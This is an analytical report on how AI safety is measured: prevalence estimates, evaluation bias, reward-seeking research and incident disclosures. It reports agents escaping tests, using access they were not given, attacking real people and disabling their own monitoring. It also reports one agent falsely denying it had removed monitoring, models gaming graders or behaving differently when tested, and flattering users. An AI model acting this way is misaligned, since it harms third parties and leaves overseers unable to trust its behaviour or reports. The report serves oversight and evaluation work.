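False alarms also lower the measured failure rate. If the detector flags a student's essay about a sad novel, the chatbot will almost certainly respond well, and the company counts another success. Adding 800,000 such conversations to the 800,000 real ones from the first example would lower the rate from 5% to 2.5%.

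### OpenAI's estimates for ChatGPT

In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of the first factor for three kinds of risky conversation on ChatGPT. The percentages below come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Platformer converted them into numbers of people, based on ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users at the time.

| Possible signs of | Users in a given week | Messages | People in a given week |
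|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

One person can show several kinds of sign, so adding the rows together would overstate the number of people. In the suicide row, the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

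OpenAI warned that because these conversations are so rare, small differences in method can change the results a lot. It had to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. It compared the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Messages with signs of psychosis or mania are estimated to be equally rare, so wrongly flagging one harmless message in 10,000 could nearly double the estimate, as with rare violations on the invented platform.

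OpenAI did not publish its detector's precision or recall with the estimates, so readers can't correct for such errors.

The estimates also depend on what else people do with ChatGPT. If users sent twice as many messages about homework and code, the share of messages with signs of suicidal thoughts would fall by almost half, though just as many people would be in danger. As ChatGPT gains users, the same percentage represents more people. According to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026. If the rate were still 0.15% of users, that would be at least 1.35 million people.

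A weekly rate of 0.15% also leaves the yearly rate uncertain. In a stable group of users, the share who showed signs of suicidal planning at least once in a year could range from 0.15%, if the same people did every week, to 7.8%, if different people did each week.

### Three measures of one improvement

OpenAI also reported on the second factor. It had updated ChatGPT's default model on 3 October with help from more than 170 clinicians, and estimated that responses falling short of its standards had become 65 to 80% less common. It measured the change in three ways for each kind of conversation:

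| | Fall in bad responses in production | Score on automated tests | Fall in failures implied by the scores | Fall in bad responses, as rated by clinicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 65% | 27% → 92% | 89% | 39% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 65% | 77% → 91% | 61% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 80% | 50% → 97% | 94% | 42% |

The columns have different baselines. The production and automated figures compare the update with the 15 August 2025 version of GPT-5, while the clinicians compared it with GPT-4o, an older model. The clinicians found smaller improvements, which may mean that they were stricter than the automated grader or that GPT-4o handled these conversations better than the August model did. Clinicians' ratings of the August model would have shown which, but OpenAI didn't include any.

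For production traffic, OpenAI reported only relative reductions in failure rates. A 65% reduction could take the rate from 20% to 7% or from 1% to 0.35%. Without the rate itself, nobody outside the company can estimate how many people received a bad response. The 65% reduction for self-harm also reflects additional safeguards that OpenAI introduced alongside the new model, so it is the right measure of what users experienced but doesn't isolate the model's effect.

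The automated tests are *offline evaluations*, in which the company runs a model on prepared test cases outside real use. OpenAI chose cases likely to produce bad responses and warned that the error rates don't represent average traffic. A hard test makes sense because a model that already scores 99.9% has little room to show improvement.

But the way OpenAI chose the cases can exaggerate the gain. The *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says the company built the tests around cases where its existing models were not yet giving ideal responses. Suppose an old model and a new one are equally good, and each fails on a random 10% of 10,000 difficult conversations. If the test uses only the 1,000 conversations that the old model got wrong, the old model will score 0% and the new one about 90%.

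The addendum's results fit this explanation. Two of its thirteen test sets, on mental health and emotional reliance, did not exist when the August model launched. Failures fell by 90% on one and 95% on the other. On the eleven existing sets, the change in failures ranged from a 58% fall to a 12% rise, with falls of 47% and 44% on the two self-harm sets. However, OpenAI had been working on mental health, so a successful update would also produce larger gains there, and the scores alone aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

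The two documents also give different descriptions of what seem to be the same tests. The announcement describes a score of 92% as the share of responses that comply with "desired behaviors", while the addendum describes it as the share that contain no disallowed content. A chatbot could meet the addendum's standard with a cold, useless reply.

Clinicians are a better guide to whether a reply would help, but they often disagree. Any two reached the same verdict on 71 to 77% of responses. If each had rejected 30% of responses, they would have agreed on 58% by chance, and an agreement of 74% would give a Cohen's kappa of only about 0.4. Their samples were also small, at 507 to 677 responses per subject. If half of the 677 mental health responses came from each model and clinicians rejected 40% of GPT-4o's, the margin of error for the 39% improvement would run from about 23% to 51%, so the differences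 between the three subjects may be due to chance.

All three methods showed an improvement in every subject, which is good evidence that the update helped. The production figures are the most relevant to users, but they depend on a detector that only OpenAI can check. The clinicians' ratings depend least on OpenAI's software. None of the three methods measured whether users were any safer afterwards.

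OpenAI separately estimated that its latest models stayed "over 95%" reliable in long conversations chosen for their difficulty. How reassuring that is depends on whether the figure measures whole conversations or individual replies. At 95% reliability, if it measures conversations, one in twenty of them contains a bad response. If it measures replies, and failures are independent, a conversation with 50 replies has a 92% chance of containing at least one bad one.

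### Adler's objection and the updates of 2026

The day after the announcement, Steven Adler, who used to lead product safety at OpenAI, objected that the company had left out earlier prevalence figures, so the public could not tell whether things had improved. In an essay for the New York Times, which DT Next reprinted in edited form as *Moral hazard*, he asked for regular reports on mental health, perhaps every quarter, like those that Meta, YouTube and Reddit publish on other subjects. He had argued before that AI companies prefer to publish what reflects well on them, according to Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis*.

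He is right about prevalence, because OpenAI gave only a single estimate of how many users were in distress, though it did compare its model's responses with those from August. The newsletter Deepfake Watch goes further and calls statistics without historical context "corporate theater". That seems unfair to a company that volunteered the figure of 0.15%, which was bound to produce alarming headlines, and explained why the figure might be wrong.

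Regular reports would help only if OpenAI kept its method stable or measured the effect of each change. The company has cautioned that future figures may not be comparable because it keeps refining its definitions. It could address this by running the old and new detectors on the same sample of conversations, as described earlier for platforms.

Platformer hoped for new data within six months to a year. OpenAI's February 2026 update gave no new prevalence figures. It described new tests that simulate long conversations and a planned feature that would let adult users name someone for ChatGPT to notify if the user seemed to need support. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) also gave no new prevalence figures and reported results only from internal tests.

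The May update concerned risks that become clear gradually. ChatGPT can now keep short "safety summaries" of earlier conversations, so it can recognize a dangerous request that would look innocent on its own. OpenAI reported that safe responses in long single conversations improved by 50% for suicide and self-harm and by 16% for harm to others. When the risk was spread across several conversations, it reported improvements of 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others on the default model of the time.

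These percentages are not comparable with those from October, which described falls in bad responses. A 50% improvement in safe responses could be a rise from 60% to 90%, which cuts failures by 75%, or a rise from 20% to 30%, which cuts them by only 12.5%. OpenAI gave no starting scores, so readers cannot convert one measure into the other.

The May tests did include a check on overreaction. A chatbot could score very well on risky conversations by suggesting a crisis line to everyone, including people who show no sign of risk. OpenAI tested ordinary conversations with and without the safety summaries and found that users had no meaningful preference. Reporting this comparison every time would make it harder for a team to improve its safety score by making the chatbot worse for everyone else.

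### Bans, misuse reports and usage analysis

AI companies also publish numbers, most of them without a denominator, about deliberate misuse, general usage and the behaviour of *agents* (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by browsing websites and running code).

| Number | Unit | Denominator | What could lower it without reducing harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account bans | One account | None | Weaker detection |
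| Published misuse cases | One operation that the company chose to describe | None | Fewer investigators, or several operations in one report |
| Share of conversations on a risky topic | One conversation | All conversations analysed | More conversations about other topics |
| Disclosed agent incidents | One case, of any size | None | Less monitoring, or a higher threshold for disclosure |
| Cheating rate on set tasks | One test run | All test runs | Training on similar tasks |

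Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes the number of accounts it bans. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also publish reports on spies, fraudsters and propagandists they caught using their models. Ban totals have the same faults as a platform's action count, and with AI, a ban also doesn't take back what the model already provided. A company that bans 1,000 fraudsters after their first request has prevented much more harm than one that bans 1,000 after a month of help with phishing emails. The misuse reports are more informative about how criminals work, but investigators choose which cases to write up, so five cases one year and ten the next don't show that misuse has doubled.

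Usage analysis does have a denominator, the number of conversations analyzed. In Anthropic's system, Clio, a model summarizes conversations and leaves out identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and analysts see only groups above a minimum size. This protects privacy and can reveal uses that nobody thought to look for. But the minimum size can hide rare uses. If a few dozen people use a chatbot to extort teenagers, their conversations may never form a group large enough for analysts to see.

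To find such rare cases, OpenAI has worked on LASER, which its *Alignment Research Blog* describes as a method that uses simple classifiers and reasoning models to pick out conversations worth evaluating. The resulting sample is good for finding failures, but like Pinterest's samples, it would need weighting to estimate how common those failures are.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) looks for model failures by examining how users respond. Like Bejar's surveys, this method can find problems that no policy covers, because users can still object to them. It should work well when an agent deletes the wrong file, but less well when a chatbot flatters the user. In a Stanford experiment with more than 1,000 volunteers, described by Platformer, people rated chatbots' responses more highly when the chatbot endorsed their behaviour. A user may well thank a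 chatbot for confirming a delusion, and the method could then miss the failure.

### Nineteen published cases of misbehaving agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then set up a public page for cases of *misalignment*, in which a model does something its developers neither authorized nor wanted. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the page listed 19 cases by mid-October.

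In one case, a model downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data from a government website that had at first blocked it. In another, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and spent money from the wallet to finish a task.

The page's total of 19 cases is nearly useless for judging whether OpenAI's models are getting safer. A case can be a single purchase or a whole pattern of behaviour. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes one in which a model wrote instructions in its own notes to ignore its developers. OpenAI found 27 affected notes, which could be counted as one incident or as 27. The total also doesn't show how many tasks the agents completed without trouble.

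Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, but that may mostly reflect when OpenAI started looking closely. The four cases it added in October all dated from June, but it learned of three of them only in August or September. Sources differ on when the earliest case happened. Forlini dates it to January, while Fried and Sabin mention uploads of data to public websites in October and January.

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning (training by reward) and evaluation traffic. That should increase the number of cases it finds, even if its models behave better, so the wider monitoring would be unwelcome to a manager who wanted a lower number.

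Disclosure also depends partly on judgement. Under the procedure OpenAI announced in September, any employee can flag a case, and safety and alignment teams then review it. OpenAI promises to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within twelve. Complex cases take longer. These deadlines limit the delay after someone notices a case but don't shorten the months before that. They could also give a busy reviewer a reason to classify a case as complex. Employees can appeal to senior leadership if reviewers decide against disclosure, which is a sensible protection.

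Before this procedure existed, OpenAI did not disclose an incident in which its agents had used a German wiki as a message board. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reported that, after outsiders exposed it, the company said it had considered the incident similar to ones it had already shared and that the field had no clear standard for such reports. Fortune (2026) reported that no American law required disclosure at the time. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents to its AI Office within 15 days, and the worst within two, but these reports don't automatically become public.

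Catalogues from outside the companies have the same weakness. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from the AI testing organisation METR, lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. *Your AIs don’t do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, lists 3,607. The second number is much larger mainly because it includes unverified complaints from public posts, which an AI model sorted into categories. The project rates 41% of its cases as having done no real damage and 3.4% as severe. Both catalogues would probably grow if twice as many people used agents, even if each agent became somewhat more reliable.

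OpenAI's monitoring of its own staff's coding agents comes closer to a proper measurement, since a system reviews the conversations as they accumulate. AINews reports that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts and none triggered the highest level. Many of the 1,000 came from staff deliberately testing the system. An alert also doesn't confirm a failure. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which documents a similar tool for customers, warns that the tool can flag legitimate activity and miss real problems.

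The internal monitor flagged every case that employees had independently reported. This is a good sign, but the comparison tests the monitor only on misbehaviour that a person could notice. A case that both employees and the monitor missed would not affect the result, just as violations that nobody found don't affect a platform's proactive rate.

AI graders can make more serious errors than a platform's labellers. In the hospital case, the grader didn't consistently treat the model's unauthorized download as a problem. A labeller's mistake only makes the estimate wrong, but if a company uses a grader's scores in training, a missed violation also rewards the model for committing it. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher whom Forlini quotes, thinks this may have contributed to the Hugging Face attack. In the most recent of the 19 cases, from 6 October, the misbehaving model was itself a grader,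 and it tried to upload fraudulent reports of its findings.

### Gray Swan's comparison of cheating rates

Outside testers can give every company's models the same tasks, so they can calculate rates and compare them across companies. In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which publicly tracks results on 17 safety tests. One test measures how often agents cheat on ordinary work, such as by tampering with the program that scores them or deleting another team's files to free up space. The result is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios.

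OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives rates of 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. These are percentages of runs, although Faisal describes some of them as percentages of scenarios.

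With only 25 scenarios, small differences mean little. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the gap between 4.1% and 62.8% is far too large to be chance. An agent could average 4% by cheating occasionally in every scenario, or by cheating every time in one scenario and never in the rest. A customer whose work resembles that one scenario should avoid the second kind of agent. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so customers can check for this.

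The rates don't show how often agents cheat in real use, where the mix of tasks is different. Gray Swan keeps its test items private, which makes it hard for a developer to train on them. But the rate could fall because a developer trained on similar tasks or because a model behaved better when it recognized a test. Undetected cheating would also lower the rate. The UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, treats its own cheating rates as lower limits because the automated monitor it uses to count cheating may miss some.

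The choice of test also affects which companies look good. According to Faisal, Google's newest models cheated more than OpenAI's and Anthropic's but were among the best at resisting *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads. A company that advertised only one of these results could mislead its customers even if the result was accurate.

The failure rate for safeguards against chemical weapons requests counts each attempt separately. GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards failed in 1.4% of attempts. If attempts were independent, someone who tried 50 times would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Gray Swan found that safeguards weaken under sustained pressure, so a low failure rate per attempt offers limited protection against a patient attacker.

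Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest. It also sells private evaluations to AI developers, possibly including those it ranks, so it has some reason not to offend them. It is still more independent than a developer's safety team grading its own model.

### What counts when a company launches a model

These numbers describe users and models, not which results earn a safety team promotions or more staff. In its announcements about sensitive conversations, OpenAI doesn't mention how it rewards the people who did the work. It does say that it added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies other than suicide to the standard safety tests for its future models. If a poor score can delay a release, the team will be under pressure to improve it, whether or not anyone's bonus depends on it.

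In spring 2025, OpenAI released and later withdrew a version of ChatGPT that flattered users and agreed with absurd ideas. The incident suggests that a harm can reach users when a company doesn't measure it. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) claims that the company's safety team had pointed out the risks, but managers launched the update because it would make more users return each day. Adler writes that OpenAI later admitted it had not tested for this kind of flattery, though such a test would have cost less than $10 in computing power.

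If both accounts are right, the people who wanted to launch could cite a measured gain in daily use, while those who objected had only their judgement. Holmstrom and Milgrom's model would predict this competition between growth and safety. The commentary is openly hostile to OpenAI and makes claims about managers' motives that its writer could not easily have known to be true, so it is weak evidence of why they made their decision. A test for flattery would have given the objectors a measurement to cite as well, though it might not have changed the managers' minds.

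## Models that behave differently when they are tested

A test for flattery would have helped OpenAI only if the chatbot behaved the same way in the test as it did with real users. Spammers on a social platform adapt to enforcement, but a published post doesn't change when a labeller opens it, whereas an AI model produces new behaviour in every test. Its training rewarded whatever a grader scored highly, and it can sometimes tell a test from real use.

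If a model behaves differently when it is tested, there are three ways its test results can look better than its behavior in real use. For example, a coding agent may occasionally get an impossible task and should then admit that it can't be done.

The developer may have trained the agent on cases too similar to the test. The agent would then admit that it can't solve impossible coding puzzles, which it was trained on, but fake a result when a customer's spreadsheet task is impossible. A new test with different cases would probably reveal this.

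The agent may also be *reward-seeking*, meaning its behaviour depends on what it expects the grader to reward. Such an agent admits failure if it expects the grader to check for honesty, and fakes a result if it expects the grader to check only whether the program runs. A new honesty test might miss this, because the agent could also work out what that test rewards.

A model has *evaluation awareness* when it recognises that it is probably being tested. This distorts the test result only if the model then behaves differently. A reward-seeking model might do so, but so might a model that has only learned to be careful in situations that look contrived.

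### How recognition lowers a failure rate

Suppose a model fails in 1% of the tests it recognises and in 4% of all other cases. If it recognises 70% of tests, then

measured failure rate = 0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 4% = 1.9%

If the model never mistakes real use for a test, it fails 4% of the time in real use, more than twice its failure rate in the test.

| Share of tests recognised | Failure rate in tests | Failure rate in real use |
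|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.0% | 4% |
| 70% | 1.9% | 4% |
| 90% | 1.3% | 4% |
| 100% | 1.0% | 4% |

The bias distorts trends even more. If the developer's next model recognises 90% of tests instead of 70% and is otherwise identical, measured failures fall by almost a third even though users notice no difference.

An evaluator could try to correct this by discarding the tests that the model recognised. Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act, and a program can search it for remarks about being tested. But if the model mentions only half of the tests it recognises, the other half stay in the results. The corrected failure rate would be 2.4%, which is closer to 4% but still far too low.

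A test can also overstate the harm a model would do in real use. A model that concludes that its surroundings are simulated may do things it would otherwise avoid, because it believes no real person could get hurt. This *simulation awareness* is different from suspecting that someone is checking the model's conduct, although a model can have both at once.

### Evidence that training can produce reward-seeking

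A model that tries to please its grader behaves the same as a model that does what its developers intend, as long as the grader rewards what the developers intend. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) therefore made what the grader rewards conflict with what the developers intend. The researchers, from OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research, used snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of training.

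The researchers made two copies of each snapshot and trained them on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and OpenAI leaders who want honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. None of the documents described how AI models behave, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. The researchers did not state the grader's preference in the prompt, because a capable model might recognise that as a test.

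Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish its coding task. The table shows how often each copy broke the promise.

| Snapshot | Documents say the grader rewards finishing | Documents say the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

A safety team that tested the late snapshot only where the model expected a reward for honesty would have recorded 9% and missed the 87%.

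The pattern was similar in a second test, where the model could succeed only by falsifying reports to a regulator. It also appeared in trivial coding style choices, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later snapshots increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or OpenAI's leadership. When the documents described a conflict between users' and the leadership's preferences, with no grader involved, the results changed comparatively little. This makes it less likely that later snapshots had simply become better at absorbing documents. However, on two of the four main sets of tasks, the increase was small and the evidence was mixed.

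Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had trained to please a known party. It identified the right party in nearly every comparison. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. They also applied the method to models that others had trained to cheat on coding tests. One of these shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 before the cheating training, and another shifted by 15 points, compared with 2.

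The o3 snapshots came from a training run without safety training, so the 87% doesn't describe a product that anyone used. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published snapshots from before and after this kind of training, and did not find the effect. That was a course project on one model, and Olmo's training may have been lighter than o3's, but the result is a reason not to treat reward-seeking as inevitable.

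Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that more varied training, with the same computing power, favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward.

When training includes many kinds of task, trying to guess what the grader wants can earn rewards more often than any habit specific to one kind of task. Suppose a model gets 10,000 training episodes. It tries to guess what the grader wants in 1% of them and uses a habit specific to that kind of task in half of them. Both approaches succeed equally often. With ten kinds of task, each specific habit gets about 500 chances to earn a reward and the guessing gets 100. With a thousand kinds, each habit gets only five, while the guessing still gets 100.

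In an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in the training cases can similarly make reward-seeking reasoning dominant, even if it is very rare at first. Neither result shows how common reward-seeking is in released models. But both are awkward for developers, who usually add varied cases to keep a model from fitting a test too closely.

### Replays of the UK AISI's incident

The UK AISI has some of the best evidence on how evaluation awareness complicates comparing models. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity test, with internet access switched on, in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 was supposed to retrieve data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model took actions that affected real people or organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real software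 project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. AISI (2026) says no real-world harm resulted.

Mythos 5 had referred to its targets as "personas", so it may have attacked because it thought they were part of the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026). Agents on long tasks periodically summarize their work and continue from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack, added evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, and let the model continue. Another program simulated the results of the model's actions, so nothing reached the internet.

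With about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that an attack would be harmful and outside its task. But it continued the attack in every run, even with 16 additions. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. A safety test that only asks models what they would do could therefore make them look much safer than a test that lets them act.

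The researchers then built 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see how often models would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. All the models ran without their usual cybersecurity safeguards.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
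| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The two zeros have different implications. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because the attack seemed difficult, so the rate might rise in an easier setting or with a more capable successor.

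Anthropic's newer models did far better than Mythos 5, but their output also mentioned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, meaning a test of whether a model respects its limits. Mythos 5's output mentioned this in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues are therefore not confident that better alignment explains the improvement.

Opus 5 would have to recognise nearly every test for recognition to explain the whole improvement. If it attacked in 60% of the tests it didn't recognise and in none of the others, it would need to recognise more than 98% of all the tests to attack in only 1%. Some of the improvement is therefore plausibly real, but nobody can measure exactly how much, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test in 45% of cases, compared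 with 2% in its reasoning.

GPT-6 Astra's 32% may instead overstate how often it would attack on the real internet, because in 89% of its runs it stated, correctly, that the results of its actions were fabricated. The attacks were outside its instructions whether or not the results were real.

### Signs of awareness in system cards

Developers have begun to check a model's internal activity, as well as its written reasoning, for signs that it recognizes a test. Højmark and colleagues summarize several results from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. In about 5% of sampled training episodes, Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity showed signs of grader awareness, though neither the prompt nor the model mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, unspoken reasoning about graders increased during training. Suppressing the internal pattern for the grader changed the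 model's behavior and reduced the reward it earned.

Failure First's summary of the system card for Mythos Preview, an earlier model, puts unspoken evaluation awareness at about 29%. A test score could therefore be biased even when the model's chain of thought doesn't mention testing.

The most direct way to measure the bias is to suppress a model's awareness of being tested and repeat the test. In one such experiment, as summarized by Longterm Wiki, spoken awareness fell from about 80% to between 0 and 40%, and misbehaviour rose from 0% to between 1 and 9%. This account is second-hand, and interfering with a model's internal activity may change its behaviour for other reasons. Still, the bias calculation predicts such a rise in misbehaviour, and OpenAI says that awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

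### Missing records can look like good behaviour

Watching real use avoids many of these problems, but only if the monitoring stays on. In October 2026 OpenAI described two cases in which its agents weakened their own monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that on 3 October an agent working on a repair switched off automatic alerts to the security team. It had earlier been told not to send messages while searching the chat history, and treated this as a reason to suppress the alerts too. The second agent, while moving a program to a new system, removed the program's monitoring to match a reference version and then falsely told the user that it had not.

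OpenAI suggested this could be "benign" over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation yet. The incidents happened during internal coding work, and OpenAI did not consider them among its most severe, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Revises Agent Review as Researcher Flags Oversight Risk* (2026) reports that no automatic check stopped either run and that OpenAI has since revised one of its review checks.

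OpenAI found both cases, so they were counted. But suppose a company has 10,000 agent runs, 100 of which contain serious misbehaviour. Records are missing for 200 runs, including 30 of the 100 bad ones. The company counts the other 70 and reports a rate of 0.7% instead of 1%, so failures that remove their own records make the metric look better.

The company should therefore publish how many runs have no complete record. Readers could then work out that the true rate is between 0.7%, if none of those runs had an incident, and 2.7%, if all of them did. If the share of runs without a complete record rises from one quarter to the next, a fall in reported incidents does not by itself show that the true rate fell.

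### Random samples of real use

If the records are complete, a random sample of real conversations measures what users experience, even if the model behaves better in tests. The model may sometimes mistake real use for a test and change its behavior, but users experience that behavior too, so it belongs in the sample.

Some behaviour may appear only when a model is in real use. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, Anthropic reviewed Mythos Preview for 24 hours before using it widely as an agent inside the company. The most concerning behaviour emerged only later, during monitored internal use.

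The disadvantage of counting failures in real use is that people have already encountered them. Using a model internally first limits the damage, but it may miss some failures because a company's engineers don't ask the same things as a lonely teenager.

Privacy protections also leave gaps in the sample. OpenAI's research on ChatGPT has used only conversations from people who let the company use their data to improve its models, with identifying information removed. It has excluded temporary chats, business accounts and conversations with attached files. Someone with an embarrassing or dangerous question may be especially likely to choose a temporary chat. If a tenth of conversations are excluded, and the model fails in 5% of those but in 1% of the rest, the true failure rate is 1.4%, while the rate in the sample is 1%.

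Outsiders usually can't take such a sample at all, because, as OpenAI acknowledges, AI companies generally can't share private conversations with them.

### Replaying old conversations before a release

OpenAI has also used real conversations to test new models before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took past ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. Automated graders then counted the bad replies. After the release, the same graders counted bad replies in real traffic, so the researchers could check their forecasts. Researchers rarely compare rates before and after release this directly.

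The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, although the forecasts used a method they had improved after the release.

Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 comparisons where the real rate had changed by a factor of at least 1.5. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that made earlier models misbehave, was right in seven.

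Replay did less well at predicting the rates themselves. For GPT-5.4, it came closer than the usual test in six of nine categories. But a forecast of no change from the previous model did about as well overall, and replay beat that forecast in only 11 of 20 categories. Replay was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, which matter most for a release decision.

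The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their large errors to differences between the replay software and the real product. They say they have since fixed the main difference, and that without any such differences the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

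Replay's greatest strength is its results on evaluation awareness. The researchers showed conversations involving GPT-5.2 to a separate copy of that model and asked whether each was real use or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's own reasoning for remarks about alignment tests.

| Conversations | Classified as a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test |
|---|---|---|
| Real use | 5.4% | 0.018% |
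| Replayed | 5.1% | 0.007% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% |
| Tests for cheating to earn reward | 100% | 1.2% |
| SWE-Bench (programming tasks) | 100% | 0% |

If a model failed in 1% of the cases it judged to be tests and 4% of the others, and judged cases to be tests at the rates in the middle column, its failure rate would be 3.84% in real use and 3.85% in replay, but about 1% in the tests for scheming. A model that can identify a test when asked won't necessarily think of it unprompted, so this calculation probably exaggerates the bias in the ordinary tests. Replay would have hardly any bias either way.

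The comparison was favourable, however, because GPT-5.2 was continuing conversations from its own deployment. Before a release, the new model has to continue its predecessor's conversations, and it might detect that the earlier replies aren't in its own style.

Replay has the same privacy gaps as sampling real use. It also generally tests a single reply, so it can miss harm that builds up as the user and the new model respond to each other. In early trials, though, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts. Old conversations also can't show what people will do with a feature that didn't exist yet.

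Replaying conversations can also miss very rare failures. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including a case. Williams and colleagues suggest stratified sampling, which platforms already use for rare violations.

The check after release can also miss the graders' mistakes, because the same graders produced both the forecast and the rate it is checked against. If they overlook half of all deceptive replies, both figures will be half as large as they should be, and the forecast will look accurate.

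Outsiders can use a weaker version of the method on any company's model. Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, with each of three models. The resulting forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. The WildChat forecasts correctly identified which of two models would do better 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%, so they are weak evidence about a single release.

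### Tests built from real tasks

Replaying a chat is fairly easy because the model only has to write text. But an agent may run hundreds of commands, and a company can't let an unreleased model repeat them on live systems. Evaluators therefore build artificial settings that resemble real work. For example, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested models as coding assistants inside an AI lab.

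In one kind of test, the UK AISI checks whether a model will continue sabotage that is already under way. Mythos Preview did so in 7% of cases, Claude Opus 4.6 in 3% and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. The institute advises caution in interpreting these results because models increasingly recognise tests and the tests cover only some kinds of misbehaviour.

Models can recognize a test even when its content is realistic. SWE-Bench uses problems from real software projects, yet GPT-5.2 classified every SWE-Bench run as a test. Williams and colleagues found that the detector relied mainly on obvious signs in the format, such as exam-style questions.

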